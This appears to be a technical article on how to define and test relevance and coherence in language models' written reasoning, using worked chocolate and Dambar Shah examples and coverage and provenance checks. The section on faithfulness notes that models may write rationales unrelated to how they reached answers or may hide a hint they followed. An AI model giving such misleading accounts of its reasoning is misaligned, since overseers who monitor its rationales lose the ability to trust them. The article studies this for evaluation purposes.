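# Relevance and coherence in model-generated reasoning: how to define them and test for them

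## What is tested and why the final answer does not show it

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. People call this text a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a rationale. The technique spread after Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples into the prompt, and the largest models solved more than twice as many of the grade-school math word problems in GSM8K. Current models reason in writing without examples, sometimes over many pages.

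Relevance and coherence are properties of the rationale. Roughly, a rationale is relevant if it uses the question's own numbers, entities and relations, and coherent if each step builds on what came before. A reader can check both without knowing the right answer.

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides a model's input and output into a query, a trace and an answer. The query is the whole input, including any reference text, such as encyclopedia pages, supplied with the question. The trace, or rationale, is whatever the model writes between the query and the answer. A step is one unit of the trace, usually a sentence or a line, that states or derives something.

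Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, show what a rationale consists of with two small problems. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the model has to say how many are left. The other asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah, a seventeenth-century king of Gorkha in what is now Nepal. Good rationales for the two look like this:

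| Problem | Step | Bridging objects | Language template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leah | 1 | 32, 42 | what Leah had, what her sister had |
| Leah | 2 | 32 + 42 = 74 | what they had in total |
| Leah | 3 | 74 - 35 = 39 | what was left after eating |
| Dambar Shah | 1 | Dambar Shah, Krishna Shah | ... was the father of ... |
| Dambar Shah | 2 | Rudra Shah, Krishna Shah | ... was the child of ... |

The answers are 39 and Rudra Shah. Bridging objects are the items a model has to go through to reach these answers. Wang and colleagues define them as numbers and equations in arithmetic, and as the entities on either side of a relation in factual questions. Some are already in the question (32, 42, 35, Dambar Shah). The model has to calculate 74 and 39, and recall Krishna and Rudra or find them in a document. The language template is all the text around the bridging objects, including the words that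 make 74 a count of chocolates.

### Right answers from bad reasoning, and the reverse

Most benchmarks score only the final answer, because that is simple, objective and comparable across models. But the score is a poor measure of the reasoning, which can be flawed when the answer is right or mostly sound when the answer is wrong.

When only the final answer is scored, a model that adds 32 and 42 correctly but then writes 74 - 35 = 38 gets zero, the same as a model that wrote gibberish. This chain gets full marks: 42 - 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 - 6 = 39. The 6 has no source, and the difference between the sisters' chocolates has no bearing on how many are left. Wang and colleagues wrote that chain by hand as a deliberately bad example to put into prompts. They wrote another for the question about Dambar Shah's grandchild: Dambar Shah was king of Gorkha, Dravya Shah established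 Gorkha, and Dravya Shah had a child named Rudra Shah. The final name is right, but none of the steps shows that Rudra Shah is Dambar Shah's grandchild.

Models rarely produce such reasoning unprompted on easy problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 rationales from LaMDA 137B, a Google model of the time, that had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found that only two had done so by chance. They also read 50 rationales with wrong answers and judged 46% of them almost correct, apart from a calculator error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. So on problems at that level, scoring by the final answer usually erred by being too harsh on the reasoning.

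Checking only the final answer misses more reasoning mistakes on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics look for the earliest mistake in solutions by twelve open Qwen and LLaMA models. Of the solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a mistake on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the 51.8% as evidence that a correct answer does not guarantee a valid trace.

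That number should be read with caution. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experts counted missing justifications as mistakes, alongside false statements. The team also discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly because the experts could not agree on them. The trend is more reliable than the number, since every model made more such mistakes on the harder sets. Results were worse under a stricter standard. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the final answer was right, the full solution was correct 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1 and 14.3% for o3-mini. Both models are now several generations old.

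*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) provides newer data on factual questions. It collected rationales from ten models on questions that come with their own source passages, and annotators marked every step that the passages did not support. On the multi-hop factual questions, like the Dambar Shah example, 51.6% of the rationales with at least one unsupported step still ended in the right answer. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from *ProcessBench*, which measures how many right answers were reached through reasoning that contains a mistake. The *GRACE* sample also leans toward difficult cases, because Pham and colleagues picked ones on which automatic judges had disagreed.

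A right answer can also mislead whoever grades the reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), language models graded solutions on a scale from 0 to 3. They almost never gave full marks when both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. When the reasoning was flawed but the answer was right, Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of solutions and o1 to 74.8%. Solutions with right answers may have scored higher partly because a mistake that leaves the answer intact is often small. But the difference suggests that graders rely on the answer when they should be judging the steps.

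### Cutting a rationale into steps

Any test that scores steps needs to know where one step ends, and the field has no agreed rule, as *TRACES* (2026) notes in its own list of methods. Four are common:

- cut at the end of each sentence;
- cut at line breaks, usually at blank lines;
- run a semantic role labeling model, which finds who did what to whom in a sentence, and treat each such claim as a unit;
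- ask a language model to insert the boundaries.

The choice of unit affects the score even for Leah's chocolates. Cut into sentences, the rationale with the slip, 74 - 35 = 38, has two sound steps out of three. Cut into claims, with "Leah had 32" and "her sister had 42" counted separately, it might have four out of five. If the model printed everything as one paragraph and the test cuts at blank lines, the score is zero out of one. The choice also affects coherence, because a test of order needs at least two steps. If a rationale uses 74 before deriving it, but both lines fall inside the same unit, the test misses the fault.

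In *ReCEval*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) planted errors in good reasoning chains and measured how well their correctness score tracked the errors at different step sizes, using a correlation on which 1 would be perfect. For errors made by swapping, the correlation was 0.38 with sentences as steps, 0.28 with single claims and 0.13 with the whole chain as one step, so smaller steps are not always better. Their method also gives a chain the score of its weakest step, so each additional step adds another chance of a low score.

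Long rationales are usually split at blank lines, whose placement depends on each model's formatting habits. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had so many blank lines that the resulting steps were fragments, while others ran several pieces of logic together in one block. They deleted all line breaks and had a Qwen model insert new ones. The model also altered the solution in fewer than 0.5% of cases, a small risk that matters because the text itself is being tested. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) adds that a blank line can fall inside a code snippet or an algebraic derivation, so it splits only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. *StepWiser* (2025) splits by purpose. Each unit should do one job, such as setting up an equation, and a new one begins when the job changes.

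Formatting can also distort comparisons between models. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) describes a case where the prompt instructed models to put each step on its own line, but the rule for separating steps split the text at blank lines. If a model followed the instruction exactly, its whole rationale counted as a single step. Under the same rule, the share of excluded steps ranged from 0% to 14% across four models.

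How a rationale is divided matters less for some purposes. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) split 100 long rationales into paragraphs and then into sentences, with an average of 111.7 paragraphs or 182.3 sentences per rationale, and found much the same overall mix of reasoning activities either way. But that result averages over many units. A test used to identify a faulty step can't rely on such averaging, and its scores mean little unless the rule for dividing the rationale is reported with them.

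### Whether the text is a true report

All of this concerns whether the steps in the text use the right material and are coherent. Whether the text describes the computation that produced the answer is a separate question, which researchers usually call faithfulness.

The Leah problem illustrates how much a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind its answer. It is one of the eight examples Wei and colleagues used in their prompt, so it may well appear many times in the training data of a model trained on text from the web. Such a model could retrieve 39 from memory and then write a flawless derivation that played no part in finding it. Conversely, the bad chain that ends in 45 - 6 = 39 could be an accurate record of a muddled calculation. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought a window into the model's behavior, but said that fully characterizing the computation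 behind an answer remained an open question.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) says that faithful reasoning requires steps that are causally relevant, a conclusion that depends on them, and an account complete enough to help someone understand or predict the model's behavior. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same requirement as information passing from the prompt through the rationale to the answer, without bypassing the rationale. Whether a rationale meets these requirements is a causal question that reading the rationale alone cannot settle. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

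Papers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. Lee and Hockenmaier found that many use it to mean only that a text is consistent with its question or earlier steps. Pham and colleagues distinguish "context faithfulness", which is support in the source passages, from "process faithfulness", which is a match with the model's own reasoning, and note that a step can have either one without the other. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts a rationale as unfaithful if the model made it up afterwards to justify an answer, but also if the chain has gaps, contradictions or irrelevant parts. A coherence test could therefore do fairly well on that benchmark without detecting any invented justification.

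### Who needs the tests

Tests of reasoning are most directly useful to developers who train models on their own reasoning. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and earns a reward whenever the final answer is right. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in three models, 20% to 40% of the attempts with right answers contained unreliable reasoning, as judged by another model. These attempts earned the same reward as sound ones. As one model trained further, its accuracy rose but the flawed share stayed at about 30%. Penalizing flawed attempts slowed early progress but gave better results in the end. Ding and colleagues think flawed successes help a weak model get started but hold back a stronger one, which is a reason not to filter them all out early in training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes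 a larger departure from answer-based rewards, in which a proof-writing model is trained together with a verifier that checks its proofs.

Evaluators need the tests when a task asks for an argument. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) grades written proofs for 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, because answer-only benchmarks reveal little about whether the argument is valid. For half of the problems, the model must also produce the object it says exists, such as a tiling or a coloring, and a program checks it. When a highly rated proof failed that check, the team often found a hidden gap in it. Grading the text can therefore also miss errors, so a mechanical check is worth having wherever the task allows one.

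People who monitor models by reading their reasoning need faithfulness, which tests of relevance and coherence do not measure. A failed test can still give them a reason to look closer. If the rationale for Leah's chocolates makes no sense and the answer is still 39, the model may have found the answer in a way it did not write down. A rationale that passes is much less informative, since the model that had memorized 39 would pass too.

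## Definitions of relevance and coherence

Wang and colleagues introduced relevance and coherence to explain a surprising result. When they put hand-written bad rationales into prompts, including the chain that ends in 45 - 6 = 39, the models still reasoned fairly well on new questions. The bad rationales were relevant and coherent, as good ones are.

Both apply separately to bridging objects and to language templates, which gives four definitions:

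- Bridging objects are relevant if they are exactly the numbers or entities that the question mentions.
- Language templates are relevant if they are about the same entities and relations as the question and allude to what it asks.
- Bridging objects are coherent if they come in the right order, so that no equation or entity depends on one that appears only later.
- Language templates are coherent if the descriptions come in the right order in the same sense.

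The first definition can't be meant for 74 or 39, which the question about Leah's chocolates never mentions. It makes sense only for the objects that a rationale starts from. For each definition, Wang and colleagues give a rationale that fails it:

| What fails | Leah's chocolates | Dambar Shah's grandchild |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of bridging objects | Leah had 19 and her sister 31; 19 + 31 = 50; they ate 29; 50 - 29 = 21 | Metis Amando, David Amando and Randall Amando replace the three Shahs |
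| Relevance of language templates | 32, 42 and 35 are inches of hair; 39 is how many more inches Patricia must grow | Krishna is Dambar's husband and Rudra is Krishna's brother, so the answer is a brother-in-law |
| Coherence of bridging objects | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 32; the total was 74 - 35 = 39; after eating 35 they had 42 left | Krishna was the father of Rudra; Dambar was the child of Krishna |
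| Coherence of language templates | After eating 32 they had 42 left; originally Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 35; the total was 74 - 35 = 39 | Dambar was the child of Krishna; Krishna was the father of Rudra |

They destroyed relevance by swapping in other numbers, names or wording and adjusting the later steps to match. The rationale with 19 and 31 is therefore a correct solution to a different problem. They destroyed coherence by shuffling one component and leaving the other in place. In the last row, the numbers run 32, 42, 74, 35, 39, as in the good rationale, so checking only the numbers would reveal no error. But the words are out of order, so the sisters eat chocolates before anyone has any.

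The two incoherent rationales about Dambar Shah are less clean examples because shuffling changed what the sentences claim as well as their order. Both now falsely make Dambar the child of Krishna. If someone swapped the two true sentences, putting the one about Krishna's son first, most readers would accept the result, because neither fact depends on the other and only the conclusion needs both.

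### Coherence in set notation

Wang and colleagues define coherence in words. The following formula restates the idea in set notation and does not come from their paper. Step $k$ is coherent if

$$I_k \subseteq Q \cup R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_{k-1} \cup B$$

where $I_k$ is the set of inputs that step $k$ uses, $Q$ is the set of objects in the question, $R_i$ is what step $i$ produced, and $B$ is the background knowledge that the tester permits.

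In the good rationale for Leah's chocolates, the last step uses 35, which comes from the question, and 74, which comes from the previous step. If the last step is moved to the front, it fails because 74 has no source. An input has to be a number together with what it stands for. Otherwise, a step containing "after eating 32" would pass because 32 is in the question, even though they ate 35.

The formula is looser than the original definition in one way. Wang and colleagues count a rationale as incoherent if 32 + 42 = 74 comes before the rationale has introduced 32 or 42. The formula allows that step because both numbers are in the question. Under the original wording, a tester would have to flag every rationale that starts with the sum. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses the looser definition. It has a language model find the premises of each step and numbers the question as Step 0, so that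 any later step can draw on it.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises more strictly, as a minimal set of earlier steps from which a reader can verify the step. The set is minimal if removing any member makes the step unverifiable. The formula doesn't require this. It tests whether a step's inputs were available, while a minimal set of premises also shows which earlier steps the step depends on, and this matters if one of them turns out to be wrong.

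$B$ is the hardest part of the formula to define. In the question about Dambar Shah, almost everything has to come from background knowledge unless the question includes a document. If $B$ is empty, the good rationale fails at its first step, since the question does not name Dambar's son. If $B$ contains every true fact about the Shah kings, any true sentence passes, and the coherence test becomes a fact check. One compromise is to let a step introduce a new fact only about an entity already named in the question or an earlier step. The step from Dambar to Krishna then passes, and because it names Krishna, the step from Krishna to Rudra can pass too. However, swapping the two true sentences now causes a failure, even though the swap is harmless.

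*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule much like the formula. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language in which a program can check what follows from what. The program then tests whether the step contradicts or follows from what is already established. If it does neither, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, any supplied document or common sense, and the program tests the step again. In the paper's worked example, Charlie was born in 2005 and a step gives his age in 2023 as 18 or less. This follows only with the added premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. If the model finds no adequate premise, the step counts as ungrounded.

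The results depended heavily on that search. When Feng and colleagues ran the checker without generating premises, the share of rationales that passed fell from 45.2% to 3.3% on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems with written rules, from 25.3% to 2.9% on biomedical questions, and from 15.2% to 0.6% on questions about tax law. The drop suggests that ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated, and that nearly all of it would fail under a strict reading of the formula. It does not isolate the effect of background knowledge, because the missing premises could come from the question or a document as well as from common sense.

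### Whether a relevant step has to help

Wang and colleagues call a rationale relevant if it is about the question. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also require a relevant step to address a necessary part of the solution, as well as being well grounded in the question. They based this definition on school rubrics for assessing mathematical reasoning. They are not fully consistent, since they mention only the grounding in their abstract.

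The two readings disagree about a step in the first bad rationale, where Leah's sister has 42 - 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah. The step uses the question's numbers, is about the right people and chocolates, and is true. Wang and colleagues therefore count it as relevant, though they also call it completely unhelpful for solving the problem. Under Do and colleagues' definition, it should not count as relevant.

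*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) has a similar case. Mr. Doe buys 10 concert tickets at 40 dollars each, and Mr. Benson buys 12, with 5% off each ticket beyond the tenth. The question is how much Mr. Benson paid. A rationale that begins by calculating that Mr. Doe paid 10 × 40 = 400 dollars uses numbers from the question, but the paper marks the step as irrelevant because Mr. Doe's spending has no connection to Mr. Benson's. The same equation would have been a good first step if it had been about Mr. Benson, since his first ten tickets also cost 400 dollars and the two discounted ones bring his total to the correct 476. Only the words "Mr. Doe paid" make the step irrelevant, so a test that extracts the numbers and ignores the language template would miss the problem.

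Whether a step contributes can also depend on what comes after it. The ten extra chocolates contribute nothing in the bad rationale, but another rationale could continue with 32 + 32 + 10 = 74 and then subtract 35. Do and colleagues judge each step from the question and the earlier steps alone, so that knowing the outcome doesn't bias the judgment, but the judge then has to guess whether the step will be useful. A judge who reads the whole rationale can see whether it was, but may overrate a step that helped by luck or underrate a sensible one that didn't help. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* acknowledges that judgments of relevance are subjective and aims its test at steps that are clearly off topic.

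Researchers also disagree on how much to penalize an irrelevant step. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, label each step as relevant or irrelevant to answering the question, but an irrelevant step does not make the chain incorrect. Do and colleagues give a whole solution a relevance score of 1 if every step is relevant and 0 otherwise. *REFACT* (2026) includes relevance in its "factuality" score, which a judge model assigns from 1 to 5, rather than scoring it separately. A true, well-supported fact lowers that score if the answer doesn't need it.

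### Three readings of coherence

Coherence has at least three meanings in this literature. Wang and colleagues mean correct order. Lee and Hockenmaier mean that earlier steps have satisfied a step's preconditions. Their example is a step that adds 42 to 16 when nothing before it explains where the 42 came from. For Do and colleagues, a coherent step follows logically from the preceding steps. Applied to Leah's chocolates, the readings give different verdicts:

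| Step | Correct order | Preconditions supplied | Follows logically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 - 35 = 39, placed before 32 + 42 = 74 | fails | fails | fails |
| 74 - 35 = 39, with 32 + 42 = 74 deleted | passes | fails | fails, unless the judge fills the gap |
| 45 - 6 = 39 | passes | fails | fails |
| 74 - 35 = 38 | passes | passes | fails, unless slips count only as incorrect |

The third row comes from the bad rationale that Wang and colleagues describe as still appearing coherent overall. They point out that the 6 is unwarranted, but the steps are in order, so their definition of coherence doesn't exclude it. A test of whether each step's preconditions have been supplied would catch the error.

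The second row shows how a step can be valid but incoherent. With the line that derives 74 removed, the subtraction uses a total that no earlier step establishes. It is still valid because 74 can be derived from the question. Lee and Hockenmaier make the same point about shuffled rationales, where a step's premise may be missing from the earlier steps although the step can still be deduced from the question. This distinction between validity and coherence holds only if the question can be used to judge whether a step is valid. Lee and Hockenmaier also report a narrower definition, common in work on factual reasoning, under which a step is valid if the previous steps directly entail it. Under that definition, the subtraction would also be invalid, and validity would be hard to distinguish from coherence.

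A weaker definition of coherence requires only that steps not contradict each other. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* tests for this, usually calling it "logical consistency" but once "logical coherence". The unexplained 6 would pass this test, because no earlier step contradicts it. *REFACT* uses a much stricter definition, which counts contradictions, circular reasoning and unjustified inferences as failures of coherence.

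"Follows logically" can also be defined more or less strictly. In a medical case, the evidence usually makes a diagnosis probable without proving it. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, therefore accept an inference if it is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point. They score this as validity and score coherence separately, based on whether the response introduces premises before using them and connects its conclusions to the evidence.

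Definitions also disagree about steps that follow from an earlier mistake. Suppose a rationale has 32 + 42 = 73 and then 73 - 35 = 38. The second step is coherent in all three senses, because it correctly uses the result of the first. Mukherjee and colleagues call it an accumulation error, meaning a step that is valid by itself but has a wrong premise, and distinguish it from a native error such as the bad addition. Jacovi and colleagues leave logical correctness undefined for any step after a logical mistake, but not for steps that rely on a false fact. If a rationale gets the population of Texas wrong and then correctly compares it with California's, their annotators mark the comparison as logically correct and record the false figure separately.

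### Where the two notions fit among four criteria

Lee and Hockenmaier reviewed the criteria in use and sorted them into four:

- Factuality means that reliable sources support the facts in a step. Its narrower form is groundedness, which means that the step is true to the question and any documents supplied with it. In mathematics this includes using the question's correct numbers and constraints.
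- Validity means that the step contains no logical error. In arithmetic this is mostly a matter of correct calculation.
- Coherence means that the previous steps have satisfied the step's preconditions.
- Utility means that the step contributes to reaching the correct final answer.

A step can fail several of these at once. Relevance is not on the list, because the word covers two things that the survey separates. A step can be relevant to the question, in that it works with what the question supplied, and this is close to groundedness. It can also be relevant to answering the question, and this is utility. The definitions divide up as follows:

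| Definition | Nearest criteria in the survey |
|---|---|
| Relevance of bridging objects (Wang and colleagues) | groundedness |
| Relevance of language templates (Wang and colleagues) | mostly groundedness, with some utility, since the wording must allude to what is asked |
| Relevance (Do and colleagues) | groundedness and utility together |
| Coherence (Wang and colleagues) | coherence, limited to order |
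| Coherence (Do and colleagues) | coherence and validity together |

Relevance and groundedness do not match exactly. A rationale that gives Leah 42 chocolates and her sister 32 uses the question's numbers and people, so its bridging objects are relevant by Wang and colleagues' definition. But it is not grounded, because the question gives Leah 32 and her sister 42. The sum is the same either way, so the final answer does not reveal the mistake.

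Utility can be defined in two ways. Under the narrower definition, progress, a step counts if it belongs to a correct solution. In Lee and Hockenmaier's example, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, and 5 + 7 = 12 is progress because a winning sequence starts with it. The broader definition is a value function, which scores a step by how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step many times. The two definitions can disagree about the step with the ten extra chocolates. That step is in no standard solution, so it makes no progress, but a capable model that continued from it would probably still arrive at 39, so its value could be high. A value function is therefore better at detecting steps that lead a model to a wrong answer than steps that are merely unnecessary.

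Researchers first used utility as a proxy for validity because measuring it requires only the correct final answer, not human labels for each step. Lee and Hockenmaier argue that the two are complementary, mainly because logically wrong steps sometimes lead to the right answer. If a rationale has 32 + 42 = 75 and then 75 - 35 = 39, the second mistake cancels the first, so the last step scores high on utility even though it is invalid. The step about the ten extra chocolates is the opposite case, because it is valid but has little or no utility.

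Results are therefore easier to interpret when each term has one meaning. Relevance means that a step is about the question, coherence that its inputs have been supplied, validity that it is correct, and utility that it helps. If a tester combines them into one score, both the ten extra chocolates and 74 - 35 = 38 lower it, and the tester cannot tell from the score which kind of fault occurred.

### Steps that may go unsaid

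No rationale spells out everything. The good rationale for Dambar Shah names his son and his son's son, then concludes that Rudra is the grandchild. It never says that a child's child is a grandchild, and few readers would want it to. This omission is a fault if the test requires every precondition to appear in the text. A test can instead let readers fill in obvious preconditions, but then someone has to decide which ones are obvious.

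For this reason, Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence more subjective than the other criteria. They cite the statement that a part of something is present in that thing, which comes from WorldTree, a collection of explanations for science questions. One research team annotated the statement as a necessary step, and another as unnecessary.

They also cite an annotation study by Jacovi and colleagues in which five people labeled each answer. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.49 on whether evidence supported a step and 0.46 on whether a step followed logically. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label that won three of the five votes. Jacovi and colleagues moved those answers into a separate set and tested automatic checkers only on the rest. The logical labels come close to measuring coherence in the sense of supplied preconditions, since annotators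 had to decide whether each step followed from the earlier ones, but neither set of labels measures it exactly.

Such disagreement may help explain why so few tests of coherence exist. When Lee and Hockenmaier grouped published evaluators by how they work, no group had more than two that measured coherence, while for both validity and utility, several groups had three or more. They suggest building a dataset in which people mark which steps a rationale may omit.

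### What to put in writing before scoring

A tester can't avoid these choices, and two testers who make them differently will get different scores from the same rationales. The following need an answer before anyone scores the first step:

- Whether the question's contents are available from the start, or only after the rationale has restated them.
- What background knowledge a step may use. "Common sense" is too vague for this. A short list of permitted kinds, such as unit conversions and the meanings of family terms, gives two scorers a chance of agreeing.
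- Whether a relevant step only has to be about the question or also has to contribute to the solution, and in the latter case whether the scorer may read the later steps first.
- Whether coherence means order, supplied inputs or logical consequence, and whether a calculation slip also counts against it.
- What label a sound step gets when it uses a wrong earlier result.
- Which steps a rationale may leave out, with a few worked examples on either side of the line.
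- How the verdicts on single steps combine. If one step in ten fails, the rationale scores 90% under an average and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule that Do and colleagues use for whole solutions.

Some of these rules will work badly on real rationales. When a rule is changed, Jiang and colleagues, who have not yet tested agreement between raters on their own rubric, recommend recording the reason and the version, keeping the original ratings, and rescoring every affected response. They also advise against treating the second round as an independent test of the new rules, and would measure agreement only with a frozen version on responses that nobody has scored before.

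## Arithmetic: does the rationale use the question's numbers?

In arithmetic, the bridging objects are numbers, so a short program can do much of the relevance testing. It extracts the numbers from the question and the rationale and normalizes them, so that "five" matches 5. It then calculates the share of the question's numbers that appear in the rationale, and looks for the source of each operand in the rationale's calculations.

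### Extracting and normalizing the numbers

Extracting a question's numbers takes more than a search for digits. One question in Wang and colleagues' prompts is about a server room with nine computers, where five more arrive each day from Monday to Thursday. The question contains no digits, so a search for them finds nothing.

Rules for extracting a question's numbers don't work well for a coverage test if they were written for other purposes. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, measure how many digits a question makes a model handle, so their rule skips fractions and words like "three", "twice" and "half". *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) selects numbers that can be safely altered, and skips years, ordinals and fractions. A coverage test has to include number words and fractions, because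 solutions depend on them.

Normalization then puts the numbers into a common form:

- Number words become digits, including "double" (2), "half" (0.5) and "a dozen" (12).
- Currency signs and trailing zeros disappear, so $8.00 equals 8.
- Quantities of the same kind get the same unit. *FlashMem* (2026) describes a model that read "a minute and a half" as 1 minute and 15 seconds. In seconds, the question has 90 and the rationale has 75, so the program can see the mismatch.
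- Percentages and fractions need several accepted forms. A rationale may write 10% as 0.1 or 1/10, or multiply by 0.9 to take 10% off. It may halve something by dividing by 2.

The program should also ignore numbers that aren't quantities, such as the "1." and "2." of a numbered list.

To trace where each number comes from, a program has to find whole calculations. This is easy in GSM8K's reference solutions, which enclose each calculation in special brackets, and *MatheMagic* (2025) uses those brackets to extract them. Model-written solutions vary more in format. Wang and colleagues noticed that the same step could appear as "5 plus 3 is 8" or "5 + 3 = 8", and compared single numbers instead of equations. A program that traces sources has to recognize both forms.

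### Coverage and provenance

Query coverage is the share of the question's numbers that appear in the rationale:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N_Q \cap N_R|}{|N_Q|}$$

where $N_Q$ is the set of numbers in the question and $N_R$ the set of numbers in the rationale.

Coverage falls when a rationale omits one of the question's numbers, but not when it invents one. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) notes the same weakness in a related measure, which checks whether a reconstructed rationale keeps the original's numbers, and proposes an optional penalty for each extra number. That penalty would not suit comparing a rationale with its question, because it would also apply to correctly calculated numbers. The correct solution to the question about Leah's chocolates would lose points for 74 and 39, which it calculates but the question doesn't contain.

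A better remedy is to trace where each operand came from. An operand is a number that goes into a calculation, such as 74 and 35 in 74 - 35 = 39. The program starts with a list of the question's numbers and goes through the calculations in order. For each one, it looks up the operands in the list, then adds the result to the list. *MathQA* (2019), a dataset of math word problems, uses the same idea in its format, where each operation takes its inputs from the problem or from a previous step.

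Four of Wang and colleagues' rationales for the question about Leah show what the two measures detect:

| Rationale | Calculations | Coverage | Operands traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32 + 42 = 74; 74 - 35 = 39 | 3/3 | 4/4 |
| Substituted numbers | 19 + 31 = 50; 50 - 29 = 21 | 0/3 | 0/4 |
| Invalid reasoning | 42 - 32 = 10; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 - 6 = 39 | 3/3 | 5/6 |
| Patricia's hair | 32 + 42 = 74; 74 - 35 = 39 | 3/3 | 4/4 |

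In the rationale with substituted numbers, 19, 31 and 29 have no source. The 50 comes from an earlier step, but that step added 19 and 31, so the 50 can't be traced to the question either. A tester who checked only each number's immediate source would score this rationale 1/4. Tracing each number back to the question is safer, because otherwise a long rationale built on one invented number would seem almost entirely well sourced.

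The invalid rationale gets full coverage, and only the tracing finds the unexplained 6.

The rationale about Patricia's hair passes both tests although it has nothing to do with chocolates, so the wording needs its own check. One simple way is to record what each number counts and whom it belongs to, then look for both in the question. Neither "Patricia" nor "inches" appears there. A complete mismatch like this is probably rare in practice. Wang and colleagues read 20 random model-written rationales for each of their prompts that asked for reasoning, and whenever the model derived a correct number or entity, the wording of that step was also correct. They didn't report how often the wording was wrong in other steps.

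### False alarms and lucky passes

The correct rationale for the server room is 4 × 5 = 20, then 9 + 20 = 29. The 4 is the number of days from Monday to Thursday and does not appear in the question. A strict program therefore traces only three of the four operands and flags a correct solution. It would also flag any solution that used the 7 days in a week or the 12 months in a year without the question stating those numbers.

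Giving the program a list of common constants and a rule for counting days would also make it accept an invalid rationale that Wang and colleagues wrote for this question: 9 × 5 = 45, 4 × 4 = 16, then 45 - 16 = 29. The strict program flags both 4s and the 16 that comes from them, but once it accepts 4 as a number of days, every operand passes. Requiring an explicit label for what the 4 counts wouldn't separate this rationale from the valid one, because neither includes one.

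In another question, Shawn has five toys and gets two each from his mom and dad. The solution is 2 × 2 = 4, then 5 + 4 = 9. One 2 is the number of toys from each parent and the other is the number of parents, but the question contains only one "two". If the program lets a rationale use each of the question's numbers only once, it wrongly flags this solution. If it allows reuse, the solution passes, but only because the two quantities happen to be equal. Allowing reuse is usually better, since many correct solutions need the same quantity twice.

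All eight of the invalid rationales that Wang and colleagues wrote for arithmetic have full coverage. Tracing the operands, with reuse allowed, gives a more useful result:

| Question | Invalid rationale | Operands traced | No source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 15 + 21 = 36; 36 / 6 = 6 | 3/4 | 6 |
| Cars | 3 × 2 = 6; 6 - 1 = 5 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Chocolates | 42 - 32 = 10; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 - 6 = 39 | 5/6 | 6 |
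| Lollipops | 20 + 12 = 32; 32 / 4 = 8 | 3/4 | 4 |
| Toys | 5 - 2 = 3; 3 × 3 = 9 | 4/4 | none |
| Computers | 9 × 5 = 45; 4 × 4 = 16; 45 - 16 = 29 | 4/6 | 4, twice |
| Golf balls | 23 - 2 = 21; 58 - 21 = 37 | 4/4 | none |
| Bagels | 23 - 5 = 18; 18 / 3 = 6; 6 + 2 = 8 | 5/6 | 2 |

Five rationales fail under any reasonable rule, and the one about computers fails unless the program accepts the 4. The rationales about toys and golf balls pass completely, although the golf ball rationale gives the wrong answer, 37 instead of 33.

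These results probably overstate how well the method works. Seven of the eight rationales end in the correct answer, and six of those needed an extra number to reach it. A model that makes a genuine mistake doesn't need an extra number. *Distillation Contrastive Decoding* (Phan, Tran and Phan, 2024) gives four faulty rationales for the question about trees, in which a grove has 15 trees before planting and 21 afterwards. Their answers are 21, 37, 36 and 36, while the correct answer is 6. All four have full coverage, and every operand comes from the question. A provenance test doesn't check for their faults, which are in the order of the numbers, the choice of operation, the calculation and the objects.

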